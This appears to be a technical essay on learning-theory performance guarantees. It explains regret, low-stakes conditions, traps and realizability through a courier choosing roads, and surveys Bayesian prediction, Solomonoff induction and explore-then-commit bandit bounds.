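# Low-stakes performance guarantees for learning agents, and why they assume the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses

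## Regret, low stakes and realizability

In learning theory, a performance guarantee is a theorem about how well an agent will do in an environment it does not know in advance. The agent acts, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour, and the theorem limits how much worse it does because of its initial ignorance. These guarantees usually concern the long run rather than any single decision. Over that time, the agent's average result should come close to that of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

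Most of these theorems assume two conditions. The first limits how much harm a short run of mistakes can do, since a learner is bound to make some. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls situations that meet this condition "low-stakes". The second, realizability, requires the true environment to be among the possibilities that the agent considers. The two are easy to confuse because theorems often assume them together, but either can fail while the other holds.

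### The agent and its losses

Take a courier who drives either the river road or the hill road each morning and counts in the evening what share of the parcels arrived late. That share is the day's loss, a number between 0 and 1. (Much of the literature counts rewards instead. A reward of 1 minus the loss turns one convention into the other.)

An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The simplest kind is a bandit, in which the probabilities depend only on the action just taken. For example, a courier might find that a fifth of parcels arrive late on average by the river road and half by the hill road, regardless of what happened on earlier trips. The definition also allows roads that wear out with use, or a competitor who copies the courier's route. An environment is *oblivious* if the observations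 do not depend on the agent's actions, and *reactive* if they do. The courier's environment is oblivious if the courier hears traffic reports for both roads and the courier's van does not affect the traffic on either.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, based on everything it has done and seen so far. "Take the river road every day" is a policy, and so is "try each road ten times, then keep to the better one". The courier does not know his environment, and the set of environments he treats as possible is his *hypothesis class*. If he gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing any data, those probabilities form his *prior*, and the probability of a single hypothesis is its *prior weight*.

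Losses over an endless career add up to infinity for almost any policy, so theorists usually discount them. They pick a number γ a little below 1 and compute

(1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

where ℓ₀ is the loss on the first morning, ℓ₁ the loss on the next, and so on. The factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1, so that a constant daily loss of 0.3 comes out as 0.3. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) mornings carry most of the weight: a hundred if γ is 0.99, a thousand if γ is 0.999. Other authors fix a horizon of T rounds and add up the plain losses, in which case the average per round plays the same part.

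*Regret* is the agent's expected loss minus the loss of a *comparator* over the whole run. Here the comparator is the best policy for the true environment, the one a courier would follow if he knew the roads from the outset, so regret can never be negative. The hope is that regret becomes negligible as the agent's life grows longer, because early exploration takes up a smaller share of it. Ten wholly wasted mornings at the start add about 0.096 to the discounted loss if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.01 if γ is 0.999.

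A hypothesis class is *learnable* if a single learning rule, which may depend on γ or the horizon, has average regret that goes to zero in every member of the class as the horizon grows. Equivalently, total regret over T rounds must grow more slowly than T, which is called sublinear regret. Classes of bandits are learnable. The courier can mostly take the road with the lower average so far and keep trying the other, but less and less often. By the law of large numbers, the observed averages approach the true ones, so the courier takes the worse road on a shrinking fraction of trips.

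### A choice that cannot be taken back

Even a class of only two environments can be unlearnable. Suppose the courier's first trip permanently determines which of two depots he works from. Parcels are never late at the good depot and always late at the bad one. In the river world, the river road leads to the good depot and the hill road leads to the bad one. In the hill world, the roads lead to the opposite depots. The courier knows all of this except which world he is in, and he can't find that out before he sets out.

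Let p be the probability that the courier's policy takes the river road on the first morning. A courier who knew which world he was in would lose nothing, so regret here equals loss. In the river world, our courier ends up at the bad depot with probability 1 − p, so his normalised regret is 1 − p. In the hill world, it is p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Choosing the road by a fair coin flip gives a regret of 1/2 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve.

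The discount rate does not affect the calculation, because a loss of 1 every morning has a normalised total of 1 for every γ. Without discounting, the expected regret over T mornings is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. A longer life does not help, because the courier learns which world he is in when he arrives, too late to use the knowledge.

Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example with a "heaven" and a "hell" in place of the depots and credits it to a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a version in which the agent earns a reward of 1 as long as it keeps to one action, but if it takes the other action even once, it earns nothing from then on. Swapping the two actions gives the second environment. Kosoy defines a "trap" as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least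 in proportion to the length of the run. In what follows, a *trap* is instead the action that leads to such a state, and its bad consequences can never be undone.

Realizability holds for the courier, since both worlds are in his hypothesis class, but it doesn't protect him from regret. *Bayesian regret* is the average of a policy's regrets across worlds, weighted by the prior, and a policy that minimizes it is *Bayes-optimal*. If he gives each world a prior weight of 1/2, every policy has a Bayesian regret of exactly 1/2, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. If he gives the river world a weight of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy takes the river road and has a Bayesian regret of 0.1, but its regret in the hill world is still 1.

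### What "low-stakes" rules out

One response to the example is to change the comparator and ask only whether the courier does as well as possible from wherever he now is, instead of comparing him with someone who chose the right depot. At the bad depot all actions are equally bad, so he passes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, treat this change, periodic resets and environments without traps as different forms of one assumption, that good performance later can make up for any error. They find that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. The drawback, as Kosoy points out, is that algorithms designed for sublinear regret on this forgiving measure, over general enough classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

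It is more honest to repair the guarantee with a low-stakes condition, which leaves the comparator unchanged and restricts the environment so that no short run of decisions can change the long-run total by much. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much by itself. He was thinking of AI training, where only a system's average behaviour matters if its developers can retrain it before its bad behaviour does anything irreversible. He also gives a formal version in which the permitted shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions. A low-stakes situation in this sense can still be unsafe, and Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which anyone understands.

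Learning theorists rarely use his term. Some say that the environment has no traps. Others require it to be *communicating*, which means that for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a condition called *recoverability*. This condition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until some round and then switches to the best one with an agent that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their prospects from that round on shrinks to zero as the switch comes later.

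These conditions differ in how far ahead the agent looks. A wrong turn that takes a courier fifty mornings to correct is trivial if he has ten thousand mornings ahead of him, but ruinous if he has sixty. For an error that is not fatal, Kosoy bounds the normalised loss at roughly (1 − γ) times a quantity that depends on the environment. If that quantity stays bounded for a given environment, the loss vanishes as γ approaches 1. If γ stays fixed, the agent never looks further ahead. Leike and colleagues note that recoverability is then a very strong requirement, because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery over time. An environment may fail this requirement even if the agent can always recover from its errors.

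Low stakes require a limit on losses as well as the absence of traps. The courier can lose at most 1 per day. Without that limit, one morning's loss could outweigh the rest of the courier's career, even if everything returned to normal the next day. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a bandit model in which rewards have no lower limit, and its algorithm relies on caution instead of trying every option.

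An agent can also avoid traps with outside help. In Kosoy's paper, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. The agent acts alone when it is confident that an action is safe, and delegates otherwise. Its normalised regret then falls towards zero at least as fast as the fourth root of 1 − γ, even in environments with traps. The theorem doesn't need the low-stakes condition, but it still assumes realizability. The agent starts from a finite list of hypotheses, each of which pairs an environment with a way the advisor might behave, and the bound holds only if the true pair is on that list.

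### The truth on the list

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what changes when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) define realizability for an agent with a prior as the prior giving nonzero probability to the environment that generates the observations. Game theorists say such a prior contains a "grain of truth". For an agent without a prior, realizability only requires that the true environment be in the hypothesis class. A class or prior that excludes the true environment is *misspecified*.

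A positive prior weight on the true environment lets us bound the agent's regret there. Bayesian regret is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's prior weight times the regret in that environment, and no term is negative. So the regret in any environment with positive weight is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that weight. If the courier's Bayesian regret is 0.01 and he gave the true environment a weight of 0.1, his actual regret is at most 0.1. If he gave it a weight of zero, his Bayesian regret puts no bound on his actual regret.

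*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay by Matolcsi, states the general result that, for a countable class in which every hypothesis has positive weight, Bayesian regret goes to zero if and only if regret goes to zero in every member. The theorem does not cover environments outside the class. Harder proofs also rely on positive prior weights. Leike and colleagues say that two of their proofs depend on dividing by prior probabilities or taking a minimum over them, and that classes too large to give each member a positive probability would need different methods.

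Misspecification can make a learner do badly forever, even if each mistake does little harm. Suppose the courier has only one road and chooses when to leave, between 0 (dawn) and 1 (noon). He believes that his loss is a fixed quadratic function of the departure time. If he is right, three mornings are enough to find the best time, since three points determine a parabola. He tries 0, 1/2 and 1, finds losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and correctly concludes that 1/2 is best. Now suppose that the true curve agrees with his parabola at those three times but drops to 0 at 1/4, when the road happens to be empty. He still leaves at 1/2 every morning from then on, with a regret of 0.4 each time. He could try 1/4 without any loss, but none of his hypotheses gives him a reason to, and every loss he observes fits his parabola.

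The *agnostic* setting drops the assumption that the list contains the truth and compares the learner with the best hypothesis on the list instead. In classification, where a learner assigns labels to examples, the realizable setting assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. In the agnostic setting, the learner's error rate only has to come close to the lowest rate in the class, however high that is. If the class contains a perfect rule, the lowest rate is zero, and the agnostic guarantee yields the realizable one as a special case.

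An *agnostic guarantee* for an agent is a bound relative to the best member of a fixed list, such as a list of policies. After his trials, the courier who always leaves at 1/2 has no further regret against the list "leave at 0, leave at 1/2, leave at 1". This requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. But he could still be losing 0.4 a day more than necessary, so the usefulness of an agnostic guarantee depends on how good the options on its list are.

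Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its world cannot ensure that its hypotheses include the true environment simply by making the hypothesis class enormous, since an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, as large as the agent itself. Matolcsi adds a logical obstacle, since an agent with a complete model of itself could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of whatever the model predicts. Neither argument rules out a useful approximation, but the theorems assume that the class contains the true environment itself, and their proofs may not work with an approximation. A hypothesis can also be *partial*, fixing some regularities of the environment and leaving the rest open, as in "the hill road is clear on Sundays". Such a hypothesis can be true even if every complete description on the courier's list is false.

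In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes suggests dealing with traps first, which leaves a low-stakes problem where, on his reading of Kosoy, the proofs depend on realizability. How much they depend on it varies between kinds of learner. Demski and Garrabrant observe that AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers all computable environments, keeps a bound on its prediction errors without realizability, but the existing optimality results for its actions need it. For each kind of learner, then, one has to find where the proof uses realizability and see what still follows without that step.

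## A Bayesian predictor scored against its own hypotheses

The simplest learner watches a sequence and assigns probabilities to what comes next. It can't fall into a trap, because its predictions don't affect the sequence. The remaining assumption to examine is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. One guarantee holds without it.

### The log-loss bound

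Suppose we score the forecaster after each observation by her *log loss*, the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability she gave to what happened. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, so a forecast of 1/2 for the actual outcome has a loss of 1 bit, a forecast of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and a forecast of 1 has a loss of 0. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

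A Bayesian forecaster starts by giving each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h). To a whole sequence of observations x, she gives the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) h(x),

where h(x) is the probability of x under h and the sum runs over all her hypotheses. Statisticians call this weighted average a *mixture*. Her forecasts for the successive observations in x multiply to ξ(x), so her total log loss is log(1/ξ(x)).

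No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ w(h)h(x). Taking the logarithm of the reciprocals gives

log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/h(x)) + log(1/w(h)).

The left side is the forecaster's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss she would have had if she had always followed h. Her loss therefore exceeds that of h by at most log(1/w(h)). For a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1024, this is 10 bits, however many observations she makes. Her loss also can't be lower than that of every hypothesis, because the probability she assigns to the data is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the largest of them.

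This derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary picks after studying the forecaster's method. That makes it an agnostic guarantee. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts whom the forecaster trusts to different degrees. Whenever an expert predicts better than she does, she trusts that expert more, and she would be copying the expert exactly before she could lose more than the bound allows.

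### What a true hypothesis adds

The bound limits the forecaster's total excess loss but not her excess loss in any particular round. Suppose, however, that the data come from a random source μ, and that μ is one of the hypotheses, with positive weight w. On average over the data that μ produces, no forecast has a lower log loss than the true probabilities, so the forecaster's expected excess loss in each round is zero or more. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and hers.) These expected excesses add up to at most ln(1/w), and none of them can be offset by a gain in another round. When she is compared with a false hypothesis, gains can offset losses, so the total can be small even when she has large losses in some rounds.

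For a sequence of bits, Pinsker's inequality states that the expected excess in a round is at least twice the squared difference between the true probability and the forecast. Summing over all rounds gives

E[Σ (μₜ − ξₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where μₜ and ξₜ are the true and the forecast probability that bit t is a 1. If w is 1/1024, the right side is about 3.47. In expectation, then, at most 347 forecasts in an endless run miss the true probability by more than 0.1. With probability 1, the errors go to zero.

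Ray Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for a prior over all computable sources, the same prior that AIXI uses. The prior comes from running random coin flips as a program on a universal computer, which gives a hypothesis whose shortest program has k bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that if a program of length k computes the source, the expected total squared error is at most k ln √2 plus a constant. This is the formula above with w = 2⁻ᵏ. For a computable sequence with no randomness, even the unsquared errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if it converges on every computable sequence.

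Realizability for this prior means that the source is computable. Solomonoff's error bound needs that assumption, but the log-loss bound doesn't, because it compares the predictor with every computable predictor on any data. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that someone who uses the prior assumes that all possible algorithms are computable, not necessarily that the world is.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that covers the whole future, not only the next observation. If every event with positive probability under the true source also has positive probability under the forecaster's mixture, then, with probability 1, the largest gap between her probability and the true one, over all events that depend on future observations, shrinks to zero. They called this the merging of opinions. A positive prior weight w on the true source satisfies their condition, because the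 mixture then gives every event at least w times its true probability. Unlike Solomonoff's bound, the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### Beliefs that never settle

In the next example, the truth is not among the forecaster's hypotheses. The coin is fair, but she has only two hypotheses, that heads has a probability of 0.4 on every flip or that it has a probability of 0.6. She gives each a weight of 1/2, so her log-odds (the natural logarithm of her odds for 0.6 against 0.4) start at zero. Each head adds ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and each tail subtracts the same amount.

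Since the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a random walk with equal chances of a step up or down. Such a walk reaches every level infinitely often. The forecaster's odds are about 130 to 1 in favour of 0.6 when heads lead by twelve, and the same in favour of 0.4 when tails do. She will keep returning to both states and spend little time in between. After 10,000 flips, one side typically leads by around 80, which puts her odds above 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of one of two false hypotheses.

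Her first forecast was 0.5, the even average of 0.4 and 0.6. It was exactly right, but learning moved her away from it. On most flips she is now wrong by about 0.1, so her total squared error grows without limit. If the fair coin had been a third hypothesis with equal weight, the expected total would have been at most ½ ln 3, or about 0.55.

The log-loss bound still holds, so the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the better of her two hypotheses by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But forecasting the true probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.693 nats per flip, while each hypothesis gives 0.714 on average. Over 10,000 flips, each hypothesis accumulates about 200 nats more loss than the true probability would, and the forecaster does little better.

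Such forecasts can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose that before each flip someone offers her a ticket for 55 pence that pays £1 on heads. She buys whenever her forecast is above 0.55, which over a long run is about half the time on average. She loses an expected 5 pence on each ticket she buys. No single ticket matters much, but her regret against never buying grows in proportion to the number of flips.

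A larger class of hypotheses can fail too. *Laplace's rule of succession* gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s heads in n flips. It follows from Bayesian updating if the forecaster assumes that the flips are independent and considers every bias of the coin equally likely. No single bias has positive prior weight, so the log-loss bound doesn't apply directly. But a similar calculation shows that her total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias chosen in hindsight by at most ln(n + 1) nats, which is 10 bits after 1,023 flips.

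If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecasts converge to it, but opinions still don't merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. A coin with bias 0.3 is certain to have a long-run frequency of exactly 0.3, yet the forecaster always gives that event a probability of zero. If heads and tails strictly alternate, the forecasts settle near 1/2, which is the best a fixed bias can do.

But suppose the coin produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. After the block of 16 heads, 21 of the 31 flips have been heads, and the rule gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers that probability to 22/65, or about 0.34, just before a run of 64 heads. Because each block is longer than the entire history before it, the forecast swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 for ever, and it gives the wrong side the higher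 probability for roughly the first third of every block.

At the end of a long block, the forecaster's average loss is about 0.64 nats per flip, hardly better than the 0.69 she would get by always announcing 1/2. Someone who knew the pattern would lose nothing. If the forecaster had included the doubling pattern among her hypotheses with a weight of only 1/1024, her total loss over the infinite sequence would have been at most 10 bits (about 6.9 nats).

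### Errors that log loss does not reveal

Demski and Garrabrant list four things besides endless oscillation that can go wrong without realizability: calibration, estimates of statistics such as the mean, estimates of latent variables, and the identification of causal structure. They give no examples, but some are easy to construct.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 60 per cent of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.6 happen, and similarly for other probabilities. The forecaster with two hypotheses about a fair coin isn't calibrated, since heads come up on only half of the flips for which she announces nearly 0.6. Her estimate of an average can also be wrong by any amount. If each head pays L pounds, the true average payment is L/2 per flip, but she usually estimates it to be near 0.4L or 0.6L. A larger L increases this error without changing her log loss, which depends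 only on the probabilities.

A *latent variable* is a quantity that affects the observations but that nobody observes directly. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a forecaster considers only hypotheses in which it is accurate. She may predict its readings as well as anyone could and still be two degrees wrong about the temperature every day. More readings won't correct this error, because her forecasts of them are already right.

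Causal structure raises a similar problem. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms. If every hypothesis on the forecaster's list treats the needle as the cause of the storm, she can still use the needle to predict storms. Her mistake matters only when someone moves the needle by hand, because she then expects the weather to change.

### Even bits among arbitrary odd bits

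These failures involve small or badly chosen classes. Solomonoff's prior covers every computable source, but a sequence that no computable source produces can still have an obvious regularity. For example, every even bit might repeat the odd bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable rule. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but whether Solomonoff's predictor does so was an open question for years.

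The log-loss bound doesn't guarantee that the predictor learns to predict the even bits well. One hypothesis in the class treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and each even bit as a copy of the odd bit before it. This hypothesis loses 1 bit per pair, and the predictor's total loss exceeds that by at most a constant. But the predictor could do better than a coin flip on some odd bits, lose as much on the even bits as it gained, and still satisfy the bound. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi imagines a simpler case in which the even bits are always the same and the odd bits spell out warnings in Morse code that a certain even bit will be an exception. Each warning proves false and is followed by another about a later bit. Could the predictor keep expecting these exceptions?

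*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that Solomonoff's predictor can learn to predict some bits of a sequence even when the whole sequence has no computable source. Take a computable rule that, after any history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the correct bit at those positions converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. This covers tasks such as recognising handwritten characters, where the labels follow a rule but the images need not come from any computable source.

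Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop producing output, so the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The theorem holds if one rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues found a sequence in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, yet without rescaling, the probability of the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

Their proof also relied on an unpublished theorem, cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who could find no public version, prove convergence in a different way and show how fast it is. The squared errors on the bits that the rule determines have a finite sum, but the bound they prove on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the sequence's length. For classification rules that run within a fixed time limit, the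 bound on the sum of squared errors grows only polynomially with the program's length.

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the rule is noisy. Suppose each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are again arbitrary. Matolcsi conjectured that the forecast for the even bits converges to 0.9 but expected a proof to be hard.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves this for a related predictor. A *reflective oracle* is an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum's hypothesis class contains every source that such programs can generate, including the predictor itself and any hypothesis computable from its forecasts.

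This allows a better comparison, with the hypothesis that gives each even bit a probability of 0.9 of being a 1 and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. The two have the same loss on every odd bit, so the log-loss bound limits the predictor's total excess loss on the even bits to at most a constant. Since 0.9 is the true probability, the predictor's expected excess loss on each even bit is zero or more. Pinsker's inequality then gives a finite bound on the expected total squared error for the even bits, just as it did for a true source. The proof needs a true rule for the even bits but no true hypothesis about the whole sequence. It also works for rules that only give a range, such as a probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

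Kusum notes that the result does not resolve the question for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor. That predictor's forecasts are not computable, so a hypothesis that copies them may not belong to its class. Bauwens and Kuznetsov treat only rules without noise. The question Lattimore and colleagues asked therefore appears to remain open.

The same technique restores calibration. If only half of the bits with forecasts near 0.6 turned out to be 1s, a hypothesis that copied the predictor but lowered those forecasts slightly would outscore it by a margin that grows without limit, which contradicts the log-loss bound. Kusum uses this argument to show that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, for any range of forecasts that comes up often enough. The forecaster with two hypotheses about a fair coin had no hypothesis that copied her forecasts and adjusted them in this way.

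### Roads the courier never takes

A complete answer about the even bits would still not settle how an agent that uses such predictions behaves. Matolcsi is unsure whether an agent with a Solomonoff prior would learn to avoid an action that is always worse than another, even in an oblivious environment. The agent also considers hypotheses in which the environment reacts to its actions, and the prospect of a large future reward under one of these hypotheses might keep it taking the worse action.

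In a reactive environment, these guarantees have a more basic gap, because they don't cover the observations that other actions would have produced. A Bayesian agent can form a mixture over environments, and the log-loss bound then holds for the observations that follow its actual actions. Solomonoff's bound and the merging of opinions hold for the same observations if the true environment has positive weight.

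Suppose the courier has two hypotheses. Both correctly predict that a fifth of the parcels sent by the river road arrive late on average. In the first, half of those sent by the hill road arrive late, and in the second, none do. The second is true, but he gives it a weight of only 0.1. His expected loss is therefore 0.45 by the hill road and 0.2 by the river road, so he takes the river road if he always chooses the road with the lower expected loss for that day.

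Whatever happens on the river road is equally likely under both hypotheses, so his odds stay at nine to one and he takes the same road the next morning. His forecasts for the river road are as good as they could be, and his log loss never exceeds that of the true hypothesis. Realizability holds, and neither road is a trap. He still loses 0.2 a day more than he needs to for as long as he works, because he could only tell the two hypotheses apart by taking the hill road, and he never does.

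## An exploring learner in environments where mistakes can be undone

An exploring learner would try the hill road that the courier never took. It tries every action several times, whatever it currently believes, and then favours the one that did best. If no trial does lasting damage, the losses from trying every action become negligible when averaged over a long run. For two roads, the proof takes only a few lines and uses the realizability assumption at one identifiable step.

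### Three hundred trips by each road

Suppose the courier's average daily loss is 0.3 by the river road and 0.5 by the hill road, and each morning's result is independent of the others. He knows that the averages differ by 0.2, but not which road is better. Over the next 10,000 mornings, he takes each road 300 times, then uses whichever road had the lower average loss for the remaining 9,400. Learning theorists call this strategy *explore-then-commit*.

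He loses 60 during the trials, because on average he loses 0.2 more on each of the 300 hill trips than he would on a river trip. If he then commits to the wrong road, he loses another 0.2 on each remaining morning, or 1,880 in all. His expected loss therefore also depends on how likely he is to choose the wrong road.

Pair the first hill trip with the first river trip, the second with the second, and so on, and in each pair subtract the river loss from the hill loss. Each difference lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean of 0.2. The courier can choose wrongly only if the 300 differences average zero or less, which is at least 0.2 below their mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, puts the probability of a shortfall of Δ or more over m such pairs at no more than

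exp(−mΔ²/2).

With m = 300 and Δ = 0.2 this is exp(−6), or about 0.0025. A wrong commitment therefore adds at most 0.0025 × 1,880, or about 4.7, to the expected regret. The total is at most about 65, which is 0.0065 per morning. (The bound is loose. Treating the 600 losses singly instead of in pairs gives exp(−12), and almost all the regret then comes from the trials.)

With 100 trips by each road, the trials would add only 20 to the regret, but the same calculation would give a bound of about 285, because a wrong choice would be much more likely. With 1,000 trips each, a wrong choice would be almost impossible, but the trials would add 200. If the courier makes about (2/Δ²) ln T trips by each road, where T is the number of mornings, his expected regret is at most about (2/Δ) ln T + Δ. For a gap of Δ = 0.2, this bound is 92 over 10,000 mornings and 138 over a million. Because the bound grows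 so slowly, the average regret per morning goes to zero as T increases.

Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the road with the better record over the 600 trial mornings was probably the better road during the trials. To conclude that it will also be better on the other 9,400 mornings, the proof assumes that each road's mean loss never changes. This assumption follows from realizability, which requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class, because that class contains only bandits with fixed means.

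If the two roads' average losses swap on morning 601, perhaps because roadworks move from one road to the other, then with a probability above 0.997 the courier has just committed himself to the river road, which now has an average loss of 0.5. Over the remaining 9,400 mornings he loses 1,880 more than he would on the hill road. Always taking the hill road would have lost him 60 more during the trials, so his regret against that policy is about 1,820. His regret against the best policy for this environment, which switches from the river road to the hill road on morning 601, is about 1,940.

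The low-stakes condition holds throughout, because the courier loses at most 1 each morning and could change roads on any morning without penalty. Yet his regret grows in proportion to the number of mornings. Over 100,000 mornings, it would be about 19,800 compared with always taking the hill road.

### How much the learner must know in advance

The courier used his knowledge of the gap to decide on 300 trips, but he can keep his average regret small without it. A wrong commitment adds at most ΔT exp(−mΔ²/2) to the expected regret. This bound is largest at Δ = 1/√m, where it is about 0.61T/√m, because a wrong choice adds little regret when the gap is tiny and is unlikely when the gap is large. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore suggests setting m to T^(2/3), which keeps the total regret at order T^(2/3) for any gap. For 10,000 mornings this means 464 trips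 by each road, and a wrong commitment then adds at most about 280 to the expected regret.

Committing to one action after exploring adds regret. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that, for two actions with normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap Δ between their means, the best explore-then-commit strategies have a regret of about 4 ln T/Δ over long horizons, whereas strategies that never commit can reach 2 ln T/Δ. One strategy that never commits is UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which adds to each action's average reward a margin that shrinks as the learner tries that action more often, and then takes the action with the highest sum. If the average reward of an action that looked good falls, UCB can go back to the other one, though its guarantee still assumes that each action's mean reward is fixed.

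A smaller hypothesis class allows a stronger guarantee. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) gives an algorithm for a learner who knows the mean rewards of two actions but not which action has which mean. If the means differ by Δ, the algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long the run. For a gap of 0.2, that limit is about 80. The bound is possible because trying either action gives information about both. A courier who knows that one road averages 0.3 and the other 0.5 can learn which is better by taking only the river road.

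The same work shows that for some classes of only two environments, regret stays bounded if the learner sees the results of both actions every round, but not if it sees only the result of the action it took. This happens if the river road's average loss is 0.2 under both hypotheses, while the hill road's is 0.5 under one and 0.1 under the other. If the true figure is 0.5, the courier can confirm it only by taking the hill road, and each trip adds 0.3 to the expected regret. Wrongly rejecting the hill road would add more regret over a longer horizon, so the courier needs a number of trials that grows with the logarithm of T.

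These results give a learner a reason to prefer a small class, but a small class is also more likely to exclude the true environment. If the hill road averages 0.4, the courier who is sure the means are 0.3 and 0.5 loses his guarantee, while the courier who assumes only that both means are fixed keeps his.

### From finite classes to infinite lists

An agent that explores less and less often can learn any class of bandits, but for other kinds of environment, starting with a finite class is often easier. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable.

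The environments in the class can be listed as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. For each n, there is a learning rule πₙ that learns the first n environments. As the agent's horizon grows, it uses rules that cover more environments, but only once those rules perform well. At discount rate γ, the agent follows rule number n(γ), where n(γ) is the largest n, up to 1/(1 − γ), for which πₙ has a normalised regret of at most 1/n in each of the first n environments.

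For any fixed N, the regret of the rule π_N goes to zero in each of the first N environments as γ approaches 1. There are only N of them, so all these regrets are below 1/N once γ is close enough to 1, and from then on n(γ) is at least N. Since this holds for every N, n(γ) grows without limit. If the true environment is number k on the list, then once n(γ) is at least k, the agent's regret there is at most 1/n(γ), which goes to zero.

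The last step requires realizability because the true environment must have some number k in the list. The theorem also gives no common rate for the whole class, so the agent may need a much longer horizon to do well in an environment far down the list than in one near the top.

### Why a way back makes exploration affordable

In a bandit, a wrong action spoils only one round. In most reactive environments, an action also affects the situation the agent faces next, so a single error can spoil many rounds. According to the essay, any class of finite-state communicating environments is still learnable. Such an environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent may not see the state directly, but only observations that depend on it.

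The analysis is easiest when the agent sees the state. Because there are finitely many states, there is a number D such that an agent who knew the environment could get from any state to any other in at most D rounds on average. Suppose a mistake has put the agent in state s, when it would rather be in state s′. It can travel to s′ and then act as if it had been there all along. It loses at most 1 per round on the way, so it loses at most D on average by starting from s instead of s′, over any horizon. If D is 50, that is at most 0.005 per round over 10,000 rounds. There is no such D for the courier's two depots, because he can never get from the bad depot to the good one.

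The learner doesn't know the way at first, but random actions eventually reach every state, because from any state some short sequence of actions has a positive chance of leading to the target, and an agent that acts at random will eventually try it. This can take a long time. Suppose a courier can reach the best depot only by making ten correct turns in a row, with two choices at each junction, and any wrong turn takes him back to the start. He needs ten turns with a map, but 2,046 on average if he turns at random. Twenty such searches, each followed by at most ten turns to get back, reduce his total reward by no more than about 41,000 on average, which is 0.04 per turn over a million turns and 0.004 over ten million. A courier with only 1,000 turns would probably never find the depot, and the theorem doesn't cover his case because it concerns the limit of long horizons.

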